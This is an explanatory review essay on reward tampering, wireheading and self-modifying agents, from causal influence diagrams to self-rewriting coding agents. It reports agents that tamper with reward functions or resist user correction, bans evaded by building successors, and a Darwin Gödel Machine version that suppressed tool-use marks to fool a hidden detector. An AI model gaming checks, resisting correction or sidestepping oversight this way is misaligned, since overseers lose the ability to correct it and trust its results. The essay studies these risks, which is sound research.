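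Majha and colleagues based their approach on causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent's decisions can affect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues develop the method further in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They draw a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, with an arrow wherever one thing may affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

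In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step its reward is

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so d should be 1 and r should be −1, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user's square corrects both numbers. Two other squares each switch one number between 1 and −1 when the agent stands there.

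The diagram has two paths from the agent's first move to the reward, one through the positions of the objects and the other through the reward function. It doesn't have to label any move as a self-modification, since a single step may push a rock, switch a number or do neither. But because of the second path, the agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score the future by its present reward function. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards the agent counts. A longer path may remain, from the first move through the next reward function, the next move and the objects to the reward. If it does, the agent has a reason to preserve its reward function, so that its later moves will serve its present goal. The realistic agent of the 2016 model behaves this way. The longer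 path also disappears if the agent plans as though its present function will guide all its later moves.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and each agent gets everything it wants into the goal area:

| How the agent plans | What it does | Score per step by the designers' function |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the rewards it will receive | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | −1 |
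| Uses its present function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks | −2 |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes to it | Lets the user correct it, then collects the diamond | 1 |

The best of these agents resembles the ignorant agent, which is blind to changes in itself. That blindness was a defect in the 2016 model, but it helps here because the change is a correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or lets the user change it. Even an agent that lets the user change its reward function may act against what the user will later want. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, and it can predict that the user will want no more diamonds after the first million. It will start the process anyway, because its current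 reward function rewards diamonds.

Another design treats the user's real preferences as a fixed fact that the agent must discover. The user's answers then affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. In such a diagram, the agent's only possible reason to influence those answers is to make them more informative. In the grid, this agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user is reliable. The danger is that it might extract information by force.

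The diagrams also make the assumption of modification-independence easier to examine, because they show it as three sets of missing arrows. The reward function doesn't directly affect the world, it carries no information about what the world will do, and the rewards the agent counts don't depend on later versions of the function. Parfit's hitchhiker would require an added arrow from the traveller's goals to the driver's decision. The traveller would then have a reason to change its goals that the original diagram ruled out.

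An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing may affect another, so the diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, for a single decision, if a path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram creates an incentive to control that variable. A rule that uses only the diagram therefore can't rule out the incentive when such a path exists. In the proof, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the reward is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0.

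An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an incentive of this kind is about whether the best policies would gain or lose from controlling something, while an intention is about the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

With this method, the designers don't have to mark actions, but they do have to mark part of the world as the reward function and state the conditions under which they trust it, such as the agent not walking around the user. The squares that change the reward function are ordinary squares until someone decides that they represent it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a description of the grid with only states, moves and rewards can't settle whether the agent has tampered with anything.

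### Wireheading and self-modification

Researchers use "wireheading" to mean different things. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Majha and colleagues apply it to all six kinds of tampering in their table. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues used it only for false inputs, not for changes to the agent. The 2021 diagrams similarly separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

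In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time. It can put fake diamonds in its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. A self-driving car would do the same if it used a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

Whether an edit is wireheading or self-modification can depend on how the agent uses what it edits. Suppose a file on a nearby computer calculates the chess agent's reward. If the agent's goal is to receive high rewards, editing the file is wireheading, because it gives the agent more of what it already wants. If the agent uses the file to score its plans, the same edit is self-modification, because it changes the agent's utility function. A realistic agent has a reason to make the edit in the first case and to avoid it in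 the second.

An agent can also fake its rewards while protecting its code from changes. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent protects its code so that it can keep faking its rewards.

Remedies for tampering with the camera may not prevent tampering with the reward function, and vice versa. A reward function that depends on the agent's whole history could withhold reward from an agent that has covered its camera, but it can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it. An agent that scores the future by its present reward function gains nothing directly by replacing that function, but it can still gain by covering the camera if the function treats the camera's image as accurate.

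Input tampering is also hard to define. A camera with a picture in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as a change in the relationship between the input and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. Even this relationship changes when the agent turns its head, so designers have to decide how much variation to allow.

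Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs can solve the problem in the grid, because an agent that put the fake diamonds there can know they are fake. Majha and colleagues worry that the agent would edit its beliefs. But if the agent uses its present model of the world to judge the future, it can foresee that the room will still be dirty after the edit, so it gains nothing by making it.

This only works if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. A model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function written for the original model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. This defence against wireheading can therefore give an agent that foresees the problem a new reason to prevent the retraining, or to make sure that the reward function changes to match.

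## Can the agent's boundary be derived instead of assumed?

Someone has to decide which part of the world is the agent before an act can be called a self-modification. Several researchers have looked for a definition or a test to replace that decision. The robot that types a patch into its own code is a good case for testing their proposals. In this example, its controller loads the patched file at noon.

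### Four kinds of variable

One scheme adds detail to the standard loop. Besides actions and observations, it has environmental states and internal states of the agent, and four functions connect them:

a = decide(i)

e′ = execute(e, a)

o = observe(e′, a)

i′ = orient(o, i)

The agent's internal state i determines its action a. The action moves the environment from e to e′, possibly with some randomness. The agent then receives an observation o, which moves it to a new internal state i′.

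When the robot types, it changes an environmental state, the contents of the file. According to the last line, the file can affect the robot's internal state only through an observation, such as reading the screen with its camera. But the controller copies the file straight into the robot's memory, so the robot would change just as much with its camera covered. None of the four functions includes this direct effect of the environment on the internal state. The patch may also replace "decide", whereas the scheme keeps all four functions fixed.

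A modeller can keep the scheme by counting the loaded file as an observation. The program then becomes part of the internal state, and "decide" becomes the machinery that runs whatever program is stored there. But by the same rule, radiation that flips a bit in the robot's memory is also an observation. The only fixed part of the agent is now the machinery, which the patch doesn't change.

The scheme's proposers accept that the boundary is part of the model and not of the world. They expect an agent that reasons with such a boundary to remain capable after discovering this, as people did after learning that they were made of atoms. But the agent might start to treat "become a different type of agent" as one more available action.

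### Moving the boundary

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) makes the modeller's choice explicit. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair of options to the resulting possible world. The agent has no built-in inputs or outputs and need not be an object that lasts through time. Many different frames can fit the same possible worlds.

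Suppose the robot can spend the morning typing a patch that makes it better at climbing. In the afternoon it delivers parcels by lift or by stairs, and it has to choose before finding out whether the lift works. The entries are the number of parcels it delivers:

| Robot's option for the day | Lift works | Lift is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old code, take the lift | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the old code, take the stairs | 2 | 2 |
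| Type the patch, take the lift | 8 | 0 |
| Type the patch, take the stairs | 6 | 6 |

Typing the patch is something the agent does in this frame. A modeller could instead draw the boundary around the afternoon robot alone:

| Afternoon robot's option | Old code, lift works | Old code, lift broken | Patched, lift works | Patched, lift broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
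| Take the stairs | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The eight numbers are the same, but the patch is now in the columns, next to the state of the lift. The afternoon robot finds itself patched just as it might find the lift broken. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) call this move externalizing in *Cartesian Frames*. They give the example of a team, where the other members are part of the environment from one player's point of view. Here the teammates are the morning and afternoon robots.

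Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this from committing, in which an agent gives up some of its options but still faces the same environment. If a robot committed to not using the patch, the first table would lose its bottom two rows, and its columns would stay the same.

The theory also has counterparts to output and input, which it calls control and observation. An agent controls a fact if it has one option that makes the fact true and another that makes it false, whatever the environment does. It can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Garrabrant proves that no agent can control and observe the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option.

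The robot that plans the whole day controls whether it gets patched, so in this sense it can't observe whether it is patched. If the afternoon robot can check its version number, it gains the options of taking the stairs only if patched and only if unpatched. It can then observe whether it is patched but can't control it. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that, in general, as an agent's earlier choices move into its environment, the agent never gains control over anything or loses the ability to observe anything. The patch moves from what the robot controls to what it can observe because time has passed, and the edge of the robot's body plays no part in this.

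Frames can also describe a world that reads the agent's program, which the 2016 model excludes. Each row stands for a way the agent can choose to be, which need not be a movement. A single column represents Parfit's driver, who rescues only travellers who will pay. It has 99 in the row for the policy of paying and 0 in the row for keeping the money.

The results depend on what the modeller includes. Two rows with identical entries count as the same option, so if the patch only tidied the code and took no time, a table of deliveries would contain no choice about whether to type it. Adding a column can have a larger effect. Garrabrant considers an agent that can choose whether to carry an umbrella, then adds the possibility that a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. The agent now controls nothing, because none of its choices can change what happens if the meteor hits. It regains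 control if the modeller assumes the meteor won't hit.

So frames give exact rules for moving a boundary, but no reason to put it in one place rather than another. They also assume that an agent can freely choose any of its rows. In the second table, the afternoon robot can choose the lift or the stairs, even if the program it loaded at noon always takes the stairs.

### A boundary in the description

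A laptop running a program that multiplies 12 by 5 and adds 3 will display 63. Someone across the room can see the number but not the voltages in the transistors, because the air and everything else in between wipe out nearly all the detail. The information about the laptop that is still available at a distance is its output, and the information about the rest of the world that reaches the laptop in the same way is its input.

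A third proposal treats agent and environment as parts of a high-level description, which keeps only the information that survives the noise between them. The division need not exist at the level of atoms. This explains why it makes little difference whether we draw a person's boundary at the eye or at the optic nerve, since both carry much the same information about distant things. On the output side, the agent includes whatever it assumes it controls when it plans, so a driver may count the car as part of herself.

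The typing robot fits this picture badly. Engineers design cables and disks to preserve every bit, so small details that noise would otherwise remove get from the keyboard into the program, where one wrong bit can change the robot's later behavior. A description that fitted the robot before the change will then make wrong predictions, even though nothing has crossed a boundary in the underlying world. On this view, a self-modification is an event that puts a good description out of date. A modeller could avoid this with a richer description that includes the file and the controller.

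The rule about planning doesn't settle the case either. If the robot plans its edits to the file that runs it, it controls that file, so the file counts as part of the robot. But by the same rule, a file that runs another robot also counts as part of this one if this one can type into it and plans those edits too.

### One act at a time

Another approach drops the assumption that the agent persists over time and starts from a single moment of action. The actor acts once and then becomes part of the world's history. It may leave behind later actors that resemble it. Updating a memory is then a special case of self-modification, which is a special case of building a successor.

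If the patch takes 300 keystrokes, a different actor types each one, and none of them changes its own code. The last actor no longer exists by the time the controller loads the file. Typing a letter to a friend also leaves a successor slightly different from the actor, because the successor remembers the typing. The patch and the letter differ only in how much they change the successor.

Each actor depends on its successors to continue, a risk that is easy to miss when one agent seems to do all the typing. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of typing the next character correctly, the robot would complete the patch about 74 per cent of the time, and a half-typed program may not run at all.

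The proposal doesn't specify what counts as an act or how long a moment lasts. The patch could have 300 authors or just one, depending on whether a moment lasts a keystroke or a morning. The proposer means it as an aid to intuition, and accepts that the lasting agent is a good approximation for people and animals, which natural selection has made durable. Garrabrant can represent single moments with frames, but finds it more natural to think of a later self as everything the agent does from some time onwards.

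### Measuring what gets in

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, looks for a boundary that an observer could measure. He divides the world into a living system's interior (V), an active boundary that the interior mainly controls (A), a passive boundary that the outside mainly controls (P), and the environment (E). In a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only by way of P. The leak at each step, which he calls infiltration, is

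I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

This is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the environment's state improves a prediction of the system's next state when V, A and P are already known. A matching quantity measures leaks from the interior outwards.

Suppose the robot's program is in V and the file is in E, and the controller loads the file without going through the robot's sensors. If there is an even chance that a technician has secretly swapped the file for another version, infiltration is 1 bit when the file loads. If the only uncertainty is a 1 in 10 chance of one particular typing error, which the robot wouldn't notice, infiltration is about 0.47 bits. But if the robot types perfectly and remembers every character, infiltration is zero, because the file's contents are already in its memory. The measure therefore detects the technician's swap and the typing error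 but not the successful patch.

An experiment would reveal the file's effect on the robot, because changing the file just before noon would leave the robot running a different program afterwards, whatever it remembered typing. One critic of the measure similarly argues that infiltration depends on how likely each history of the world is, whereas a boundary is robust if it would hold up under various disturbances, including some that may never happen.

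Critch also requires the system to follow a decision rule that maintains both the boundary and the rule itself. Whether the robot survives its patch then depends on which rule is used to describe it. "Do what the old program would do" describes the robot only until noon, but "run whatever is in the file" describes it all day. His definition does not specify the set of possible rules.

In a comment on Critch's post, Garrabrant welcomed the approach but doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts, because some features may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. For example, the robot and the technician both control the file if they both edit it. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among joint causes, to measure how much each side controls a feature. That would assign the file to one part or the other, but the assignment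 could change if the technician started visiting more often.

### Testing for a decision

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments from the start. It defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse choosing between two squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and ice on the floor sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to going left. A thermostat doesn't adapt this way. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is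 cold.

The same kind of test can reveal why the robot types. Experimenters could connect the terminal to a different robot and make sure the typing robot knows. If it stops, it was typing to change its own code. They could then arrange for its code to make no difference to deliveries. A robot that wanted the patch only as a means to more deliveries would stop trying to install it, but one that valued having certain code would not.

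The patch causes an error when Kenton and colleagues turn the test into an algorithm. They separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's move and its position, from mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's decision rule. Mechanisms may affect each other and ordinary variables, but the algorithm returns an error if it finds an ordinary variable that affects a mechanism. A robot that patches itself produces this error because a keystroke is an ordinary variable and the rule the robot follows after noon is a mechanism. The modeller can remove the error with the same repair that the four functions needed, by treating the file as an ordinary variable that the robot's later choices depend on and the controller as the fixed mechanism.

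The test can still favour one boundary over another. A program that learned by trial and error and then had its policy frozen will not adapt to a new environment, so Kenton and colleagues generally do not count it as an agent, but they do count the training process that produced it. Similarly, suppose each version of the robot's program is rigid, but the robot writes itself a new patch whenever the building changes. The robot and its file together pass the test, though no single version of the program does. This reason for putting the file inside the boundary doesn't depend on where the hardware ends.

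However, the test doesn't pick out a unique boundary. A thermostat together with its designers also passes, since they would have built it differently for a different heater. The experimenters must also choose the variables and have a way to set each one. The proof that the algorithm finds the right decisions and goals assumes every agent makes the best choice in every situation.

### When the robot can edit the test

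The repairs to these models keep something fixed while the program changes, such as the controller that loads the file. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) considers a system that can change the fixed part too, including whatever it uses to recognise itself. Suppose the robot checks that it is still the same robot by computing a fingerprint of its file before each load and comparing it with a stored value. If it can type over the stored value as well as the program, any program can pass the check.

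Perrier represents such a system by three operators on its possible states. U updates the system, D is how it tells its own features apart, and R produces its description of itself. A fourth operator, Π, picks out the states with some property that counts as being this system. An operator preserves Π if applying the two in either order gives the same result, as in UΠ = ΠU. The system has unconditional identity if U, D and R all preserve the same Π, excluding trivial ones that pick out every state or none. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it depends on which structure an outside frame of reference holds fixed.

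When an update changes the system's distinctions, UD and DU differ. Write [U, D] for the difference UD − DU. If the self-description applies the distinctions twice, so that R = D², then

[U, R] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

The self-description therefore inherits the disturbance unless the two terms cancel. Perrier proves the general version, in which R is any finite combination of D with operators whose order relative to U makes no difference. For example, suppose the robot delivers 15 parcels an hour and describes itself as fast because its test for "fast" is more than 10 an hour. An update then raises the threshold to 20. The old description, carried forward, is still "fast", but a new one is "slow". Perrier concludes that a system that edits its own tests has no unconditional identity over time.

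The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. Describing and updating in different orders often gives different results without casting doubt on anyone's identity. A photograph taken before a haircut doesn't match one taken after it, but both show the same person. Perrier also concedes that the algebra doesn't rule out a Π that all three operators preserve. It shows only that such a Π must meet an extra condition, which most candidates would fail. A serial number engraved on the robot's frame could meet this condition. If updates rewrite only the program and its tests, and the self-description records the number correctly, then "being robot number 7" stays true after every update even though UD and DU differ.

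It is also unclear which existing systems the argument covers. Perrier lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, as a system that can change its own tests. But the same paper also lists it among systems with a fixed reference point, because its benchmarks stay the same.

Perrier's main target is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which many accounts expect to be able to change any part of itself. A robot like that could grind off its serial number and forge every record of where it came from, but it could not change its past. It would still be the product of a particular chain of updates that began with a particular robot, so descent from that robot is a property that no update can remove.

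But descent doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose the robot copies itself before noon and patches only the copy. In the afternoon, one machine runs the old program and the other runs the new one, and both descend from the morning's robot. Perrier points out that choosing between such branches requires a rule from outside the system.

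## Where is the line drawn when a rule or a working system needs one?

If a robot copies itself, someone has to decide which machine is the original before a rule about the original can apply to either. Predicting what the robot will do requires no such decision. A realistic agent compares the consequences of each option, so it refuses to load the program that does nothing, whether or not anyone calls loading it self-modification. A ban such as "never modify yourself" classifies actions before anyone weighs their consequences, so the agent and anyone checking its compliance have to know which keystrokes count.

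The line is harder to draw when the agent is uncertain which actions would change it. Suppose one of the forty terminals in the building holds the delivery robot's code, and the robot doesn't know which. Editing any one terminal then has a 2.5 per cent chance of changing the robot. A rule against actions with more than a 1 per cent chance of changing it would keep it from editing any terminal, while a 5 per cent limit would let it edit any of them. If edits take effect only overnight, the robot learns nothing as it goes, so the chance for each terminal stays at 2.5 per cent. Under the 5 per cent limit, it can therefore edit all forty in one day, even though one of those edits is certain to change it.

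### Rules about acts and goals about outcomes

Suppose the delivery robot can deliver 12 parcels an hour by cutting across a flower bed, or 10 by going round it. One designer gives it a goal that counts every crushed flower as a large loss, whoever crushes it. Another gives it the rule "never step on the flower bed yourself". The robot goes round the bed under either design.

Suppose each version can build a helper. The version with the goal will make the helper protect the flowers too, because otherwise the helper would crush them. The version with the rule has no reason to do this, since a helper without the rule would deliver 12 parcels an hour and the robot that built it would never have stepped on the flower bed itself.

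A goal about outcomes therefore extends to successors for the same reason that Gandhi keeps the pill from a stranger, but a rule about one's own acts extends to them only if something else makes the agent pass it on. The designer could add "and never build a machine that steps on flower beds", but would then have to decide whether the agent's responsibility also covers a machine that the helper builds, or a customer who buys the helper and changes its settings. People have a rough sense of responsibility that handles many such cases. For example, someone who builds a robot to hurt a friend has betrayed that friend. It is unclear whether an AI could have a similar sense that held up under a determined search for exceptions.

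A ban on self-modification covers only what one particular agent does to itself, so a successor that lacks the ban can edit itself without breaking any rule. The designers could restate the ban as a goal about outcomes, such as keeping the original code running. But that is nearly the goal of Ring and Orseau's survival agent, and it would give the agent a reason to control its successors and resist repairs.

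### Why bans leak

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro considers two ways to restrain a self-improving system, which are to block access to its code from outside or to give it an aversion to changing that code. He expects a capable system with much to gain to look for ways around an outside barrier, leading to an arms race between the system and the people restricting it. An aversion leaves the system's other reasons for improving itself in place, and it could still get most of the benefit by building an improved machine or having others do work for it.

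Making the aversion stronger doesn't close this gap. Suppose an improvement is worth 8 to the agent, and the aversion subtracts 5 whenever the agent edits its own code. The agent makes the edit and gains 3. If the aversion subtracts 20 instead, the agent leaves its own code alone, but it can still gain 7 by putting the same improvement into a separate machine, which subtracts only 1. If the aversion subtracts an infinite amount and every action has some tiny chance of altering the agent, then every action is infinitely bad and the agent can't rank them.

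Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that is capable enough to find a way around a restriction and has enough to gain from doing so, and he allows that an extremely careful restriction might work. Such a restriction would also block useful changes, which is the same drawback that a penalty for modification has in the 2016 model.

A protected core is a compromise in which the agent may change most of itself, but not the part that checks the rest. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, and suggests exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt everything else. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) constructs programs that can simulate and rewrite their own source code, and proves what it calls the completeness of self-modification for them. Such a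 program can also rewrite a safety rule in its source, so any hard limit, including a protected core, has to lie outside the files the program can write to.

With a core, the designers no longer need a general definition of self-modification. They only need a computer to check whether an action writes to certain files. But the core protects only those files. It doesn't automatically protect everything its checks depend on, and it doesn't cover the agent's methods when they are used on another machine.

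### Restraining a machine for its own sake

People might also want to restrain a machine for its own good. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) asks when such paternalism would be justified. The question arises only for machines that have the moral standing of persons, and Suber didn't think any machine of his day had it. He sets aside cases where the restraint protects others. For example, people may stop a machine that flies an airliner from experimenting on itself in flight, just as they stop human pilots from drinking, to protect the passengers.

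Suber expects such machines to be able to edit themselves with perfect precision long before they understand what their edits will do. One misplaced semicolon could leave a machine unable to understand the damage, let alone undo it. This vulnerability is a reason to intervene. But the ability to edit itself also gives the machine a freedom that people lack, and Suber holds that anyone who limits a freedom has to justify doing so. He finds no general way to weigh the vulnerability against the freedom.

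He looks for a tie-breaker in desires about desires. An alcoholic may want to drink and also want to lose the craving. A machine that knew which lines of code produced its craving could delete them, but it would do so only if its wish to lose the craving were stronger than the craving. If the craving were stronger, the machine might delete the wish instead. The power to edit therefore helps whichever desire is already stronger, which weakens the seemingly strong case for leaving the machine free to use it.

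Back-ups don't settle where to draw the line either. If a machine has damaged its own judgement, restoring an earlier version is like sobering up a friend before a wedding. If it is competent and content with its new goals, Suber compares restoring it to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. The machine could consent to restoration in advance, if it specified clearly enough what would count as a botched change. It could also try changes on a copy, but if the copy is a person too, deleting it after a failed change may be murder.

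Suber uses consent to decide what counts as self-modification. If one machine asks another to reprogram it, he counts the result as self-modification. A ban using this definition would cover changes made at the machine's request, which a ban on editing one's own files would miss. It wouldn't obviously cover building an independent successor, since that leaves the original machine unchanged.

At the end of the essay, Suber proposes a test for machines that deserve this kind of respect. He borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that people of strong character rebel when others restrain them for their own good. If a machine demands the right to modify itself and rebels against those who deny it that right, Suber would take that as a sign that it is the kind of person whose choices deserve respect. Omohundro's argument makes this a poor test, because a machine built to make paperclips has a reason to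 resist anyone who blocks an upgrade that would help it make more, whether or not it is a person.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The agent can edit its own harness with the same tools it uses for its tasks, and it can do both in one session. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

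People who build such systems have to decide where the agent's boundary lies, because they must set permissions on actual files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues drew the boundary around the harness code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the design so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-rewriting to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has been changing its own core code since February 2026 while talking to the public.

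| System | What can change | What stays fixed | How a new version gets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, instructions and workflow | The model, the tests, the archive and the way it picks parents | It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes changes | In the main experiments, the model, the tests and the way it picks parents | It joins an archive after testing |
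| MOSS | The assistant's harness | The model and the supervisor that installs new versions | Temporary copies rerun failed tasks, then the user approves |
| Ouroboros | Core code, prompts and tools | The core of a written constitution, a spending limit and a stop command | A panel of models reviews the change |

The original Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite, but the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores. It starts with one agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, a program outside the agent picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, usually favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to produce a child. The child then attempts 10 programming problems, and more if it does well.

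After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent had given itself a more precise file editor and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. When the original agent did all the modifying, the gains soon tapered off. The best new harness also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been developed with, solve 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 per cent with the original harness.

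In the Polyglot experiment, the agent ran on one language model while rewriting itself and on a different one during the tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues can treat this as one agent because they define the agent's own code as the harness. If the agent included the model, one agent would have done the rewriting and another would have taken the tests.

The same boundary allowed a cheat in a separate experiment, in which the researchers used the system to stop the model from inventing the results of tools it had never used. The harness marked each real tool use with special text. If those marks appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool, so a hidden detector looked for them there. One version stopped the harness from writing the marks, despite instructions not to change them. It got the perfect score of 2 without solving the problem, while the best version that didn't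 cheat got 1.67. The cheat was possible because the marks were inside the agent, even though the detector was outside it and stayed intact.

Other designers have drawn this line in different ways. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent not to modify tests or the code that evaluates it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) enforces the line with a fixed kernel outside the agent, which rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel's own files and grades each solution in a separate sandbox. It also holds any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain for review. Even so, two of its private test sets had flaws that the agent could exploit without editing the grader, and these went unfixed for a full iteration.

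MOSS collects conversations in which the assistant did badly, and an outside coding agent diagnoses the fault and edits the harness. If the user approves the result, a supervisor on the host computer stops the old version, starts the new one, and restores the old one if the new one fails a health check. The supervisor has to be a separate program because a program that has stopped can't start its replacement.

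In the published test, Cai and colleagues gave MOSS four office tasks that the assistant had done badly. The approval step was automatic in this run. One round added 177 lines to the harness and raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61, but only one task averaged above the 0.75 pass mark. MOSS used the same four tasks to find the fault and to measure the improvement, so the test shows that it can repair failures it has been given, but not how well the repair carries over to other tasks.

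The assistant's conversations, memories and credentials survive the switch, so it should seem to the user like the same assistant, improved. The assistant can start the process through its ordinary command line, but another program writes its new code. Cai and colleagues call this self-rewriting. It also fits Suber's definition if the assistant or its user can be said to have asked for the change. It would not fit a definition that required the agent to make the edit itself.

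Hope, the longest-running public instance of Ouroboros, chooses its own changes. People can point out faults, such as its habit of sending the same message twice, but Hope decides whether to act on them. In 161 days, it saved 1,085 changes to its own code. Reviewing models had considered 1,522 attempts and were recently blocking 63.5 per cent. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that these models may share Hope's blind spots. They report no episode in which Hope resisted shutdown. Their benchmark results, including 86.7 per cent on a test of command-line work, come from frozen versions with self-modification switched off, so they don't show how much Hope's changes have improved it.

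For Ouroboros, the agent is whatever continues a single history of memories, code and principles, and it remains the same agent even if its language model changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat switching models as a security risk, because a new model may be more capable or less willing to refuse requests. The owner can also move the line by changing what the agent is allowed to edit. In one setting the agent can't edit its own code, in another it can edit everything except protected files, and in a third it can edit some protected files after review. The stop command works in every setting, because a supervisor reads it before the agent does.

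Hyperagents moves the line outwards by letting the agent rewrite a procedure that is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. That procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change, and rewriting it is the kind of change that Koch calls structural. To test whether this helped, the researchers took hyperagents that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them produce programs that grade mathematical proofs. The transferred procedure raised the score by 0.62 when it started from a basic grading program, while the original procedure raised it by only 0.10 when it started from a transferred program. So most of the benefit came from the improved procedure. The starting programs scored zero largely because they didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do that.

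### Which changes leave an agent able to learn?

An agent's test scores can rise while its ability to learn from new data gets worse. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves the conditions under which self-modification preserves a standard guarantee about learning. It considers an agent that uses random examples to choose a classification rule from a family of rules.

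The guarantee depends on the family's capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules that accept everything above a cut-off have a capacity of 1, because no cut-off can accept the lower of two points and reject the higher. A family with more capacity can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. If the capacity is finite, enough examples will very probably lead the agent to a rule that is nearly the best in the family, wherever the examples come from, but no number of examples guarantees this if the capacity is infinite.

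Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps the guarantee if and only if a single finite cap limits the capacity of every family it could reach by modifying itself. An agent can break this condition through steps that each look sensible. Suppose it can always enlarge its family enough to fit its present data, and its utility function rewards capacity even slightly. Every enlargement then raises its utility, so the agent eventually exceeds any cap.

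Their proposed acceptance test, called Two-Gate, lets a change through only if it meets two conditions:

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

capacity ≤ K(m)

The validation error is measured on examples kept apart from training, with a margin of error of ε. The smallest real improvement worth accepting is τ, and K(m) is a cap that depends on the number of training examples, m. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. Each of the two measurements could be wrong by 0.02, so the true error has then fallen by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.40 and the best rule under the cap has an error of 0.10, the agent can accept at most 30 changes. In a simulation, an agent with this test ended with a loss of 0.350 on new data, compared with 0.409 for one that kept enlarging its family.

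A system can still learn after losing the guarantee. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than the theory would seem to allow. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk could build up over hundreds of changes, but their evidence comes from small experiments. A finite cap is also easy to satisfy in principle, because a program of at most N bits can take at most 2ᴺ forms, and a family of 2ᴺ rules has a capacity of at most N. For a one-gigabyte program, that limit is about 8 billion, which is of little use without a comparably vast number of examples. A cap's practical value therefore depends on its size relative to the amount of data. Wang and colleagues suggest letting it grow with the square root of the number of examples, so that four times as much data would double the cap.

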